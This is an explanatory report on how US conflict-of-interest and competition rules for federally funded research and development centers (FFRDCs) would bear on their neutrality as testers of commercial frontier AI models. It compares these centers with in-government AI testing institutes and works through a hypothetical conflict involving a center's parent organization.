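# Conflict-of-interest rules and the neutrality of federally funded research centers that test commercial AI

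## What are FFRDCs, and what would make a tester of commercial AI neutral?

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a long-term research body that a private organization runs for a US government agency under special rules. Most US national laboratories are FFRDCs, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists it could not easily hire as officials. As of February 2026, twelve agencies sponsored 41 centers, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for Congress (Gallo, 2026). The centers carried out 17 percent of federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024, up from 5 percent in 1953.

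FFRDCs have entered AI policy because the government needs someone to test what the most capable models can do. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers. Some policy writers want FFRDCs to do the testing, arguing that federal rules keep the centers independent of the developers. Government departments also have their own testing institutes, so the useful comparison is between FFRDCs and those institutes.

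### How an FFRDC works

The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main body of rules for US government contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024) defines FFRDCs as activities that an agency sponsors under a broad charter to perform or manage research and development, and that receive at least 70 percent of their funding from the government. The policy section, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, justifies them on the grounds that an FFRDC meets a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor its existing contractors can meet as effectively.

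The sponsor is the agency that funds, oversees and is responsible for an FFRDC. The operator is the university, nonprofit or company that runs it under contract. Some operators exist only to run one laboratory, as UT-Battelle, LLC does at Oak Ridge. Other FFRDCs are separate units of a larger parent organization, which may do other business. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, is the parent organization of the Software Engineering Institute. This separation matters because some of the restrictions on an FFRDC apply only to the unit and not to its parent.

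A written sponsoring agreement sets the center's mission and limits. It runs for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The agreement must also state whether the center may accept non-sponsor work, meaning work for anyone other than its sponsor. Before each renewal, the sponsor, which also pays for the center's work, reviews whether it still needs the center and whether the center has remained objective and independent.

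In return for this long relationship the center gets unusual access to government staff, facilities and data, including the proprietary data of government suppliers. The access is the reason for the strict language about conduct. Under both the codified rule and the *FAR Overhaul*, a plainer rewrite issued ahead of formal rule-making, an FFRDC must do the following:

- operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence
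- be free of organizational conflicts of interest
- disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

An organizational conflict of interest arises when an organization's other interests or relationships could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. Of the three types that procurement lawyers distinguish, the most important for testing is impaired objectivity, where a contractor must judge something in which it has a stake. A center must disclose its conflicts to its sponsor, but it has no duty to disclose them to the public or to the companies whose products it examines.

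An FFRDC differs from a government laboratory chiefly in who employs the staff. Scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, are mostly civil servants, subject to federal pay scales and hiring procedures. Scientists at an FFRDC work for its operator and are free of many of those restrictions. Flexible hiring was one of the original reasons for the model, and it is the main reason the model appeals to people who want the government to recruit AI researchers.

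An ordinary contractor usually bids for a defined piece of work and can sell the same service elsewhere. An FFRDC works more closely with its agency, which can give it work without holding a competition, but the center may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. Trade groups have long objected to this arrangement. Gallo cites the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, as arguing that many private engineering firms are now free of conflicts and could do some of the same work.

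Guidelines from 1967 exclude organizations engaged primarily in routine quality control and testing from FFRDC status. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, still publishes these guidelines alongside its *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*. The current FAR policy text does not repeat the exclusion, but it still reserves FFRDCs for special research or development needs. A center that worked out how to measure dangerous capabilities, and tested models as part of that research, would fit this purpose much better than one that only ran a fixed set of tests on every new model.

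### The centers that matter here

The Energy Department sponsors sixteen FFRDCs, all of them national laboratories. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (February 2026) names Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, Sandia, Savannah River, SLAC, the Thomas Jefferson accelerator facility and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until December 2025). The department's one other national laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is not on the list because federal employees run it.

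Different kinds of organizations operate the sixteen centers. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, while a subsidiary of Honeywell, a large industrial company, runs Sandia. An FFRDC's operator is therefore not necessarily a nonprofit.

Outside the Energy Department, five organizations run the centers that come up most often in discussions of AI testing.

| Operator | FFRDCs | Sponsors |
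|---|---|---|
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense |
| | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | Commerce (NIST) |
| | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security |
| | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation |
| | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce |
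| | CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services |
| RAND | Arroyo Center; Project Air Force; National Defense Research Institute | Defense |
| | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security |
| Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) | Systems and Analyses Center; Center for Communications and Computing | Defense |
| | Science and Technology Policy Institute | National Science Foundation |
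| Carnegie Mellon University | Software Engineering Institute | Defense |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Lincoln Laboratory | Defense |

Only the units in the table are FFRDCs, although people often use the term for RAND or MITRE as a whole. If RAND studied an AI model with a foundation's money and outside its four centers, the centers' sponsoring agreements would not govern the study.

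### The in-government institutes

An in-government institute is a testing body within a government department that employs mainly public servants. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

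CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The present name followed an executive order of September 29, 2026. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Documents from before that autumn use the older names for the same body.

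The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's allocation of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

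The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organization, proposes in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC devoted to AI. The laboratory would develop methods for evaluating models, look for security flaws in American and foreign systems, build the benchmarks behind international standards, and advise on export controls. CAISI would stay inside government and oversee the laboratory's work. FAS argues that such a center could recruit from the same pool as industry while remaining "independent of commercial interests".

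The proposal itself offers little support for that last claim. In addressing the FAR's conditions for a new center, including freedom from organizational conflicts, FAS says that Commerce and NIST must find a suitable contractor and that many nonprofits and universities have the expertise. This may well be true, but the laboratory's independence would still depend on the choice of operator, which nobody has made yet. The proposal also gives the laboratory a commercial purpose. Its benchmarks are meant to help US companies remain the trusted source of AI worldwide, and its expertise is meant to support export promotion. A laboratory with that mission might have no obligations to any single developer and still have a reason to prefer favorable results for American ones.

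The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a plan for the Defense Department to designate qualified existing FFRDCs as third-party assessors of frontier AI evaluation standards. The suggested centers are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute.

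### Neutrality and the channels of influence

A tester is neutral if it has no stake in helping or hurting the developer whose model it examines. An operator that earns money from one developer has a reason to be lenient with that company and possibly a reason to be hard on its rivals. An agency in a dispute with a company might welcome a damaging result.

A neutral tester must be independent of developers, so that no company can reward or punish it for what it finds. It must also be independent of the sponsoring government, so that officials cannot influence or suppress a result for their own reasons. A laboratory funded entirely by public money may be safe from pressure by OpenAI but exposed to pressure from a minister who has just announced a partnership with the company. A company-funded laboratory could have the opposite problem.

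The FFRDC rules deal mostly with outside commercial interests. They protect the government, as a customer, from biased advice, partly by tying the center more closely to its sponsor through long contracts and full disclosure. They give the center much less protection from the sponsor. Any comparison with in-government institutes has to consider the center's relationships with both commercial interests and its sponsor. Influence can come through five channels: money, access to models, people, control of publication, and control by the sponsor.

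Money is the most visible channel, and FFRDCs get almost all of theirs from the government. Federal sources paid for 98.4 percent of the centers' research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). Businesses paid for about 0.8 percent, or $256.7 million out of $31.8 billion. The Software Engineering Institute reported no non-federal research money, while non-federal sources of every kind supplied roughly 5 percent at Lawrence Berkeley and 6 percent at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Companies can also share in a laboratory's research through a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Money can also connect developers to institutes inside government. OpenAI, for example, has lobbied policymakers to give more money to CAISI, its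 own examiner.

Testing a model requires access to it, which currently depends on the developer's consent. In May 2026, NIST's CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying system can do. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company unhappy with one evaluation could make the next one harder to arrange. An FFRDC would face the same difficulty because its special access under the FAR does not oblige a developer to supply an unreleased model.

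A tester may own shares in an AI developer or hope to work for one. The pay gap between government and industry makes this a practical concern. FAS estimates that new PhDs joining AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can offer higher salaries than a government department, which should help it keep staff. Those salaries may also attract more people from the companies it tests, and some will arrive with equity.

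Whoever controls publication decides whether outsiders learn of an unfavorable result. A developer might insist on reviewing a report for trade secrets, or a department might withhold it. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, according to ABC News, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about evaluation methods, so the halt does not cover everything the center writes.

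Control by the sponsor means the power to set the tester's priorities, choose its leaders and decide whether it continues to exist. For an institute inside government, that power belongs to its parent department and ultimately to the head of government. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. FFRDC staff work for the center's operator rather than the government, which shields them from that kind of reassignment. But the sponsor has other means of control. The Energy Department supervises daily operations at its laboratories through on-site field offices, and the sponsor of any FFRDC can decline to renew the sponsoring agreement. The FAR then requires the government to phase out the center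 unless another agency takes over the sponsorship.

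## What do conflict-of-interest rules require of an FFRDC's operator?

Conflict-of-interest rules require an operator to keep its FFRDC free of organizational conflicts of interest, run the center separately from any parent organization, and disclose the center's affairs to the sponsor. The rules do not list the relationships that count as a conflict, so if a center tested AI models, its sponsor would have to decide whether the parent could also resell a developer's software or accept research money from the developer.

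The relevant rules are in FAR Part 35, which covers FFRDCs in particular, and *Subpart 9.5* (2026), which covers conflicts of interest among government contractors generally. *Subpart 9.5* contains most of the detail, including the remedies, but it was designed for purchasing, where the typical problem is a firm that advises an agency on what to buy and also hopes to make the sale. An agency that tests a commercial model for dangerous capabilities may not be buying anything, so some of the rules fit AI testing poorly.

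### The duties in the FFRDC rule

An FFRDC must operate with objectivity and independence, but Part 35 does not define either word or explain how a sponsor should measure them. It relies instead on a long relationship between center and sponsor, which *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* encourages partly because it should help the center stay objective. The reasoning is probably that a center with secure work has less need to please other customers.

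Every center has a continuing duty to be free of organizational conflicts. *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* also requires a sponsor to ensure this when it sets up a center or changes an existing center's basic purpose, and the head of the sponsoring agency must approve either step. A sponsor would therefore have to examine conflicts again if it turned an existing center into an AI testing laboratory, but probably not until the next renewal if it only added some AI tests to the center's current work.

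The general policy calls for full disclosure of the center's affairs, but the conditions for establishing a center refer to its affairs "(as an FFRDC)", and the *FAR Overhaul* keeps that qualifier. The natural reading is that a center must disclose its own work and finances to the sponsor, while the parent need not report on its other businesses. A sponsor could therefore know all about a center's tests but not that another division of the parent had just signed a sales agreement with a developer whose AI the center tests. The sponsor can ask for this information in the contract, and would need to do so if the center tests AI.

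The center must also be either an autonomous organization or an "identifiably separate operating unit" of its parent. Part 35 does not specify how separate the unit must be, and it does not require a separate board, workforce or building. Separation gives the sponsor a defined unit to supervise, but it does not remove the parent's financial interests. If the parent earns money from a developer, the center's senior managers may still answer to executives who care about that income.

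Section 35.407 of the overhaul text sets out what the sponsor's review before each renewal has to cover:

- whether the sponsor still has the technical needs that the center serves
- whether other sources could meet those needs
- how well the center performs, including its ability to maintain its objectivity and independence
- whether the center's management keeps the operation cost-effective
- whether the center still meets the criteria for establishing an FFRDC.

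The last item brings organizational conflicts back into the review, because freedom from them is one of those criteria. The head of the agency must approve the decision to continue or end the sponsorship. The review is a serious check on an operator that wants to keep its contract, but it may come only once every five years, and the sponsor conducts it alone. Part 35 does not require the sponsor to consult the companies whose products the center has examined, or to publish its findings.

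The sponsor must also ensure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively, which could be difficult for an AI laboratory. Even if an outside operator did the testing, the government would need some AI researchers on its own staff to judge whether the tests were sound. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, CAISSI would presumably do that job.

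### Which text applies in late 2026

The codified text of the FAR is still in force, but most agencies now use the overhaul text through class deviations, which instruct their contracting officers to use different wording from the codified rule. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the deviations.

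Starting February 1, 2026, the *Class Deviation* from the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) directs contracting officers to use the overhaul version of Part 35 instead of the codified one. The deviation stays in effect until the department rescinds it or the FAR incorporates it. The overhaul text therefore governs how the department deals with Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and its other centers. The codified text still governs any agency that has not adopted a deviation.

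Both versions consist mostly of instructions to agencies. An operator's own obligations come mainly from its contract and sponsoring agreement, so a change to the FAR may not alter them until the parties sign new terms.

For conflicts of interest, there is little practical difference between the codified policy and the overhaul text. The overhaul divides the codified policy's one long paragraph into numbered duties and replaces "is required" with "must". The conditions for establishing a center are almost the same in both. The overhaul's wording on competition with private firms is firmer, and the next section covers that change.

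The rewrite also kept the general conflict rules. Changes to Part 9 are mostly minor and retain all existing provisions and clauses, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide to the new text by the law firm Fox Rothschild. The Defense Department has a separate class deviation for that part, *DoD RFO Deviation Part 09*.

The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed permanent versions of Parts 9 and 35 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. The proposals give no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

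| Subject | Codified text | Text most agencies use | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs | FAR 35.017 and its subsections | Overhaul sections 35.401 to 35.409 | Proposed September 18, 2026 |
| General conflict rules | FAR Subpart 9.5 | Overhaul Part 9, with mostly minor changes | Proposed September 18, 2026 |
| New definitions and clauses under the 2022 conflicts law | None | Not adopted | Proposed January 15, 2025; left for a separate rule-making |

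### The three types of conflict

*Subpart 9.5* rests on two principles: the government should prevent contractors from holding conflicting roles that might bias their judgment, and from gaining an unfair competitive advantage. Procurement lawyers name three types of conflict, using terms that come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and do not appear in the subpart. The GAO works for Congress and hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts. A Defense Department proposal in the Federal Register (2010) traces the types to the GAO's decision in *Aetna Government Health Plans* of July 27, 1995.

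The proposed rule of January 2025 would have written the three types into the FAR. Although it has not taken effect, its definitions are the clearest official account of what the terms mean:

- Impaired objectivity exists where a contractor or its affiliate has an interest or incentive to give the government advice that is not impartial.
- Biased ground rules exist where a contractor or its affiliate, through its work on one government contract, has materially influenced the requirements or selection criteria for another. The concern is that it could tilt the later competition in its own favor, deliberately or not.
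- Unequal access to information exists where a contractor or its affiliate has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract.

Impaired objectivity concerns the quality of the work, while biased ground rules and unequal access concern fair competition for government business. This difference matters for AI testing because a bad test result can hurt a developer that is not bidding for government work. Customers and investors may react to the result, or officials may ask the company to delay a release. Of the three conflicts, only impaired objectivity clearly applies in those cases.

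The general rules cover nonprofits as well as companies, including nonprofits "created largely or wholly with Government funds", so legal form does not exempt a university or research institute. The rules also list technical evaluation among the kinds of work in which conflicts are more likely.

The subpart's specific rule on evaluation is less useful because it applies only to offers of products or services, meaning bids for government business. It prohibits a contractor from evaluating its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to ensure objectivity. Its wording doesn't cover a safety test of a model that nobody has offered to sell to the government, although the general principle against conflicting roles still does.

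Two of the subpart's examples are closer to AI testing. In one, an agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help develop a licensing system and process the applications. The contractor should not consult for any applicant during this work or for a reasonable period afterwards. In the other, an agency hires a company to study the use of lasers in communications and plans to ask other firms for proprietary information. The company must sign agreements to protect that information and may not use it to supply lasers to the government.

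The licensing example is the better model for a tester of frontier AI because its restriction covers work for any applicant and continues after the contract ends. However, the example describes a regulator, and the American government does not currently license AI models. A sponsor could adopt the same restriction in a contract, but the example does not require it to.

### Avoidance, mitigation and waiver

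Contracting officers must identify potential conflicts as early as possible and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before awarding a contract. An officer who finds a significant potential conflict must write an analysis, recommend a course of action and get approval from the chief of the contracting office. To avoid excessive paperwork, the rules require officers to formally document their judgment only when there is a substantive issue.

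Avoidance means arranging the work so that the conflict does not arise. The agency can give the task to someone else or bar the contractor from later contracts that would create a conflict. The bar must last for a reasonable fixed term and end on a stated date or after an identifiable event, such as the agency's award of the first production contract that uses the contractor's specifications.

Mitigation reduces the risk while leaving the contractor in place. The most familiar technique is a firewall, which stops information from passing between two parts of an organization. Firewalls mainly remedy unequal access to information. They do much less for impaired objectivity, because an evaluator can know which result the parent organization would prefer without seeing confidential documents.

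A waiver allows the work to go ahead despite the conflict. An agency head or a designee may waive any general rule after determining that applying it would not be in the government's interest. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and no official below the head of a contracting activity may approve it. The decision then goes into the contract file. *Subpart 9.5* does not require the agency to publish the waiver or to notify other companies that might be affected by the conflict.

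Part 35's stricter language for FFRDCs leaves it unclear whether these remedies are enough. It requires a center to be "free" of organizational conflicts and does not mention mitigation or waiver. On a strict reading, a center with a well-managed conflict is still not free of one. The waiver power also covers only the rules and procedures "of this subpart" (Subpart 9.5), so its wording does not extend to the separate duty in Part 35. On a more practical reading, a center becomes free of a conflict when its sponsor has dealt with it adequately. A sponsor that depends on a center has good reason to prefer the practical reading.

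Another problem is that the general rules concentrate on the period before an award, which suits an ordinary contract with a defined task. An FFRDC's contract may last for decades, and the sponsor adds new tasks during that time. A parent organization could form a partnership with an AI developer years after the sponsor last examined the parent's interests. To catch this, the sponsor would have to check for conflicts whenever it assigned a sensitive test, not just when the agreement came up for renewal.

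### The 2022 law and the unfinished rule

Congress tried to modernize this system with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which became law on December 27, 2022. The law required the FAR Council to define the three types of conflict, provide examples involving contractors' relationships with private and foreign entities, and write standard contract clauses. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which issue the FAR, had proposed new conflict rules in 2011 but withdrew the proposal in 2021.

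The January 2025 proposal was the response. It would have moved the conflict rules from Part 9 to a new subpart in Part 3, which deals with business ethics. Several of its provisions would have helped a sponsor supervise an AI tester:

- A bidder would have to disclose all relevant information about any organizational conflict. The contracting officer could identify particular types of client or industry relationship that might create one.
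- A contractor would have to report promptly any conflict that arose or came to light after the award.
- Where the government relied on mitigation, the approved plan would become part of the contract.
- Contracting officers would have to consider conflicts again each time they placed an order under an existing contract.

The proposal also gave the example of a consulting firm whose employees work for a regulatory agency while also working for a private client that the agency regulates. An FFRDC whose staff tested a developer's model while advising that developer would present a very similar problem.

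Part of the proposal would have loosened the rules. Under existing case law, a contracting officer must find that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. The proposal would have let the officer accept a conflict of impaired objectivity if the risk was low and manageable and the benefit of using the contractor outweighed it. It also warned officers to rely on hard facts, not innuendo, when deciding whether a conflict exists. An agency that wanted a particular laboratory's expertise might have preferred to accept the conflict, but its officials would then have had to judge how much bias they could tolerate in a test they had commissioned.

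The proposed rule has since stalled. According to the law firm Schwabe, the FAR Council left it out of the September 2025 overhaul of Part 3 and said it would address the matter in a separate rulemaking. A DOD/GSA/NASA regulatory agenda from that month still listed the case as open. The formal proposal for Part 3 followed in June 2026, and Wiley describes its changes as mainly stylistic.

The provisions could still return. Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), reports that some of the recent proposals incorporate other pending rules and a last set of four proposals should appear in 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, contracting officers can use the 2025 definitions and clauses but do not have to.

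### What the Defense Department adds

Under the Department of War text, the Defense Department also may not fund an FFRDC if a member of the center's board of directors or trustees sits on the board of a profit-making company that has a contract with the department. The restriction does not apply if the center has a conflict-of-interest policy for board members that the department has approved. It dates back to the appropriations law for fiscal 1992.

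This rule could apply to a trustee of a Defense Department center who joined the board of a frontier AI developer that sells its models to the military. The department could then continue to fund the center only if an approved policy was in place. That policy might require the trustee to stay out of decisions about AI testing.

The rule is narrow, however. It does not cover a trustee who owns shares in the developer or advises it without sitting on its board, and it does not apply if the developer has no Defense Department contract. It also does not restrict commercial agreements between the developer and the center's parent organization. Because it is a Defense Department rule, it does not cover the sixteen centers that the Energy Department sponsors.

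Limits on an operator's commercial work therefore depend mainly on the individual contract. A sponsor could use the contract or the sponsoring agreement to bar the parent from working for frontier developers. The overhaul text requires every sponsoring agreement, or the agency's own policies, to cover the center's purpose, termination arrangements, retained earnings, competition for federal contracts and non-sponsor work. The required topics do not include a plan for managing the parent's conflicts of interest, although the parties may add one.

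### Example: a parent organization that sells services built on one developer's model

A nonprofit runs an FFRDC as a separate unit. Another division of the nonprofit sells document-analysis services built on developer A's model. The services bring in several million dollars a year, and customers choose them partly because A's model has a good reputation.

The sponsor tasks the FFRDC with writing a benchmark for dangerous hacking abilities, scoring the current models of rival developers A and B, and examining a model that B has not yet released.

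Writing the benchmark could create biased ground rules. The center's engineers know A's model well because the whole organization uses it, so they might unintentionally choose tasks and formats that suit it. If an agency later used the benchmark to decide which AI service to buy, the parent could bid with a product based on A's model and benefit from criteria its own staff wrote.

The standard remedy would be to exclude the parent from that purchase. In a closely similar example in *Subpart 9.5*, a company writes the performance criteria for a purchase of computer equipment, and the agency should then exclude that company from the first purchase that follows. The sponsor could also reduce any one organization's influence by asking another center to write part of the benchmark.

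If no government purchase follows, the benchmark falls outside the definition of biased ground rules, which requires a second government contract. Developer B could still be harmed if the benchmark favored Developer A and the results became public. The sponsor would have to treat this as impaired objectivity, and could have specialists with no connection to either company review the tasks before the center used them.

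Scoring the two models clearly raises the problem of impaired objectivity. A poor safety result for A's model could lose the parent customers, while a poor result for B's model could help it. Much of the risk lies in small decisions. Suppose both models fail most of the hacking tasks at first, and the testers must decide whether to spend another week on prompts and software tools that might bring out more ability. If they stop early with A's model and keep trying with B's, A's will appear safer even though every recorded score is accurate.

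A firewall between the center and the commercial division would not solve this, because the testers already know which developer their parent relies on. The safest remedy is to avoid the conflict. The sponsor could give the scoring to a center whose parent has no business with either developer, or the parent could give up its work with A. Asking the center to score only B would not help, since the parent would still have an interest in the outcome.

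If the sponsor had no alternative center, it could reduce the room for judgment by fixing the testing procedure and the hours for each model in advance, using automatic scoring where possible, and having a second laboratory repeat the tests. The 2025 proposal recommends similar techniques, including advice from more than one contractor and work that does not call for subjective judgment. These measures would make bias easier to detect, but the parent would still have an interest in the results, so the sponsor would still have to decide whether the center was "free" of conflicts in the sense that Part 35 requires.

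Handling B's unreleased model raises a problem of unequal access to information. The center would learn what the model can do and perhaps when B plans to launch it. The commercial division could use this knowledge to adjust its products or prices, or someone could pass it to A. The 2025 definition covers only information that the government provides, so it might not apply if B delivered the model directly to the center. The existing rule on proprietary information fits better because it covers information that a contractor needs from other companies to perform a government contract.

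Under that rule, a contractor that provides advisory services must agree with B to protect the information as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose for which B supplied it. The contracting officer must get a copy of the agreement. To help protect the information, the center could also set up a firewall by keeping the model on isolated computers, limiting access to named staff and barring those staff from moving to the commercial division for a set period.

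The rule does not cover information that a company supplies voluntarily without limits on its use. Frontier developers currently provide their models voluntarily, so Developer B should state its limits in writing before it gives the center access.

The agency might decide that only this center has the necessary expertise and waive the general rules for all three tasks. It would have to record the extent of the conflict and get senior-level approval, but it would not have to tell A or B. Developer B might then hand over its most valuable unreleased product without knowing that the tester's parent earned money from its rival.

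### Relationships that the rules leave undefined

An operator that sells services built on a developer's model has a fairly obvious conflict, but many other relationships are harder to classify. A university that runs an FFRDC might accept a research gift from a developer, hold the developer's shares in its endowment, or receive free computing for its students. A nonprofit operator might get a discount on a developer's model for its own office work. Part 35 does not state whether any of these would prevent the center from testing the developer's products. It also sets no minimum dollar amount for a conflict and no waiting period after a relationship ends.

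One reason to leave this open is that FFRDCs work on subjects as different as particle physics and air traffic control, and a single list of forbidden relationships would not suit them all. Organizations with no connection to the AI industry may also lack the knowledge to test its products well, so a ban on all ties to the industry could exclude the most capable operators, particularly large research universities.

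The general rules can be specific when the risk is familiar. A contractor that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system it is not responsible for building may not supply that system or its major components, or consult for a supplier. A company can understand this restriction before it accepts the work. No equivalent rule exists for organizations that test commercial AI. A sponsor could create one by naming the frontier developers in the contract and prohibiting the parent from selling their products, advising them or investing in them during the testing and for a stated period afterwards.

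Without such terms, different sponsors could reach different conclusions about the same operator. MITRE runs six FFRDCs for several departments. If it partnered with a frontier developer, the Defense Department might consider this a conflict for the National Security Engineering Center, while the Commerce Department accepted it for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Both decisions could comply with the FAR, and Part 35 would not require either department to explain its decision to the developers whose models the centers tested.

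## What does the ban on competing with industry forbid, and whom does it bind?

The ban on competing with industry has two rules. An FFRDC may not use its privileged access to government information and facilities to compete with the private sector. It also may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. Both rules bind the center, but its parent organization may still use its other divisions to bid for federal work and sell products.

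In MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), Julie Bowen, MITRE's general counsel, describes the ban as part of what a center gives in exchange for special access to government data and resources. The ban could help with AI testing, because a developer should be more willing to share an unreleased model with a tester that will not use it to build a rival product.

### The two rules and their exceptions

The rule against using privileged access to compete has become firmer. The codified text, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, says it is "not the Government's intent" that a center do this, while the *FAR Overhaul* says centers "must not." The rule covers competition in any market, but only where the center relies on its privileged access. A center would break the rule if it studied a developer's unreleased model and used what it learned to sell a similar one, but probably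 not if it built a model entirely from public research.

The prohibition on competing for federal contracts must appear in either the sponsoring agreement or the sponsor's own policies. The codified version, *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, bars a center from competing with a non-FFRDC "in response to a Federal agency request for proposal", the document an agency issues to invite bids. The overhaul text refers more broadly to competing for federal contracts. Neither version mentions sales to private customers or state governments.

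| Subject | Codified text | Overhaul text |
|---|---|---|
| Using privileged access to compete | Contrary to the government's intent | Prohibited |
| Competing for federal work | Center may not compete in response to a request for proposals | Center may not compete for federal contracts |
| Contracts to operate an FFRDC | Exempt | Exempt |
| Parent organization and its other subsidiaries | Sponsor need not apply the contract ban to them | Contract ban does not apply to them |

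A center may answer requests for information, qualifications or capabilities unless its sponsor objects. An agency planning to buy model evaluations could therefore ask a center which tests are feasible and what they should cost, even though the center could not bid for the contract.

A center may also work for agencies other than its sponsor under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency order work through another. The work must not be otherwise available from the private sector.

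Congress created a much larger exception for research laboratories in 1994. The law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets an FFRDC of the Defense Department, NASA or the Energy Department respond to solicitations under certain federal programs if it functions primarily as a research laboratory. *235.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, part of the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, describes these as programs that promote research, development, demonstration or transfer of technology. It lists three eligible centers: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and a laboratory that IDA operates. The Defense Department's class deviation also covers this part of the supplement, but it cannot repeal the permission, which comes from a statute.

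General descriptions of the ban often omit these exceptions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* states that FFRDCs may not compete with industry or work for commercial companies. Lincoln's own agreement may be that strict, but the codified FAR lets a sponsor allow work for profit-making organizations, and the 1994 law lets Lincoln enter some federal competitions.

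### The exemption for parent organizations

Under the codified text, the ban on competing for contracts "is not required to be applied" to the parent or its other subsidiaries in their non-FFRDC operations, so the sponsor could choose to extend it to the whole organization. Under the overhaul text, the ban does not apply to them. A sponsor could probably still negotiate a separate limit on the parent's business, since the agreement may include other provisions as needed, but it could no longer extend the standard ban.

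Without the exemption, few universities would agree to run an FFRDC, because they would have to stop bidding for other government work. MIT and Carnegie Mellon, for example, do a great deal of federally funded research outside their FFRDCs.

Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research organization, is one of the two partners in UT-Battelle, which operates Oak Ridge National Laboratory under a contract described in DOE Office of Science's *Contract Management*. Battelle also bids for other federal work, which the ban allows. GAO's *Jacobs Polar Services-CH2M Facility Support Services* (2020) concerns a losing bidder's protest after the National Science Foundation awarded Battelle a contract for Arctic research support and logistics.

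The parent of a center that tests AI could likewise sell evaluation services to federal agencies, or even sell them an AI model in competition with the developers whose models its center tests. The ban on competing would not prevent this, though the rules on organizational conflicts of interest might.

### How GAO has applied the ban

A company that loses a contract to a team that includes an FFRDC can protest to GAO. The most detailed decision here is GAO's *B-243650.2, Dec 18, 1991*. The Air Force had about $6 million to spend on a device for testing equipment with high-energy microwaves. It chose Kaman Sciences, which proposed a cost of $4.7 million and planned to partner with Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia's share was $1.9 million, or 40 percent. Energy Compression Research, which had proposed $6.7 million and lost, protested that Sandia was competing with private firms.

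The Air Force replied that the ban applied only when an FFRDC was the prime contractor, and noted that the Energy Department, Sandia's sponsor, had approved the work. GAO rejected both arguments. The rule does not distinguish between prime contractors and subcontractors, so GAO considered how much the center's participation affected the competition, both technically and in cost. Sandia had supplied the technology that most impressed the evaluators, and its simpler design had helped Kaman offer the lowest price.

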